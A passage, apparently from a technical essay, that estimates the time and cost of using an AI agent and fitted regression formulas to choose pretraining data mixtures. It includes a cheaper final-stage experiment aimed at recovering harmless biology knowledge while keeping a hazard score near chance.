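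Having an agent revise the mixture after each training run is also slow. Training one model the size of EleutherAI's on 128 GPUs would take about five days, so ten successive revisions would take seven weeks. A developer with enough GPUs can train a swarm all at once, because the mixtures don't depend on one another's results. It would therefore make sense for the agent to define the domains and plan the swarm, and for a fitted formula to set the weights.

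Better formulas could reduce the number of runs. *RegMix-D* (2026) fits its predictions to the whole loss curve of each proxy instead of only the final loss, and with 128 proxies it did better than RegMix with 512. A similar reduction would lower the cost of the 4-billion-parameter swarm to about $90,000. Using the whole curve would not help with facts that the models are too small to learn, because no part of the curve would reflect them.

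A cheaper experiment would search only the final stage of pretraining. That stage held 50 billion of EleutherAI's 550 billion tokens, so repeating it from a saved model would take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours, or $2,800. The saved model would have to be trained on filtered data, because changing the last stage doesn't reliably erase what a model learned earlier. The agent could then look for harmless biology text that restores useful knowledge while keeping the hazard score near chance. On 128 GPUs, ten attempts in a row would take about five days and cost $28,000, somewhat more than the compute budget of Hugging Face's trial.
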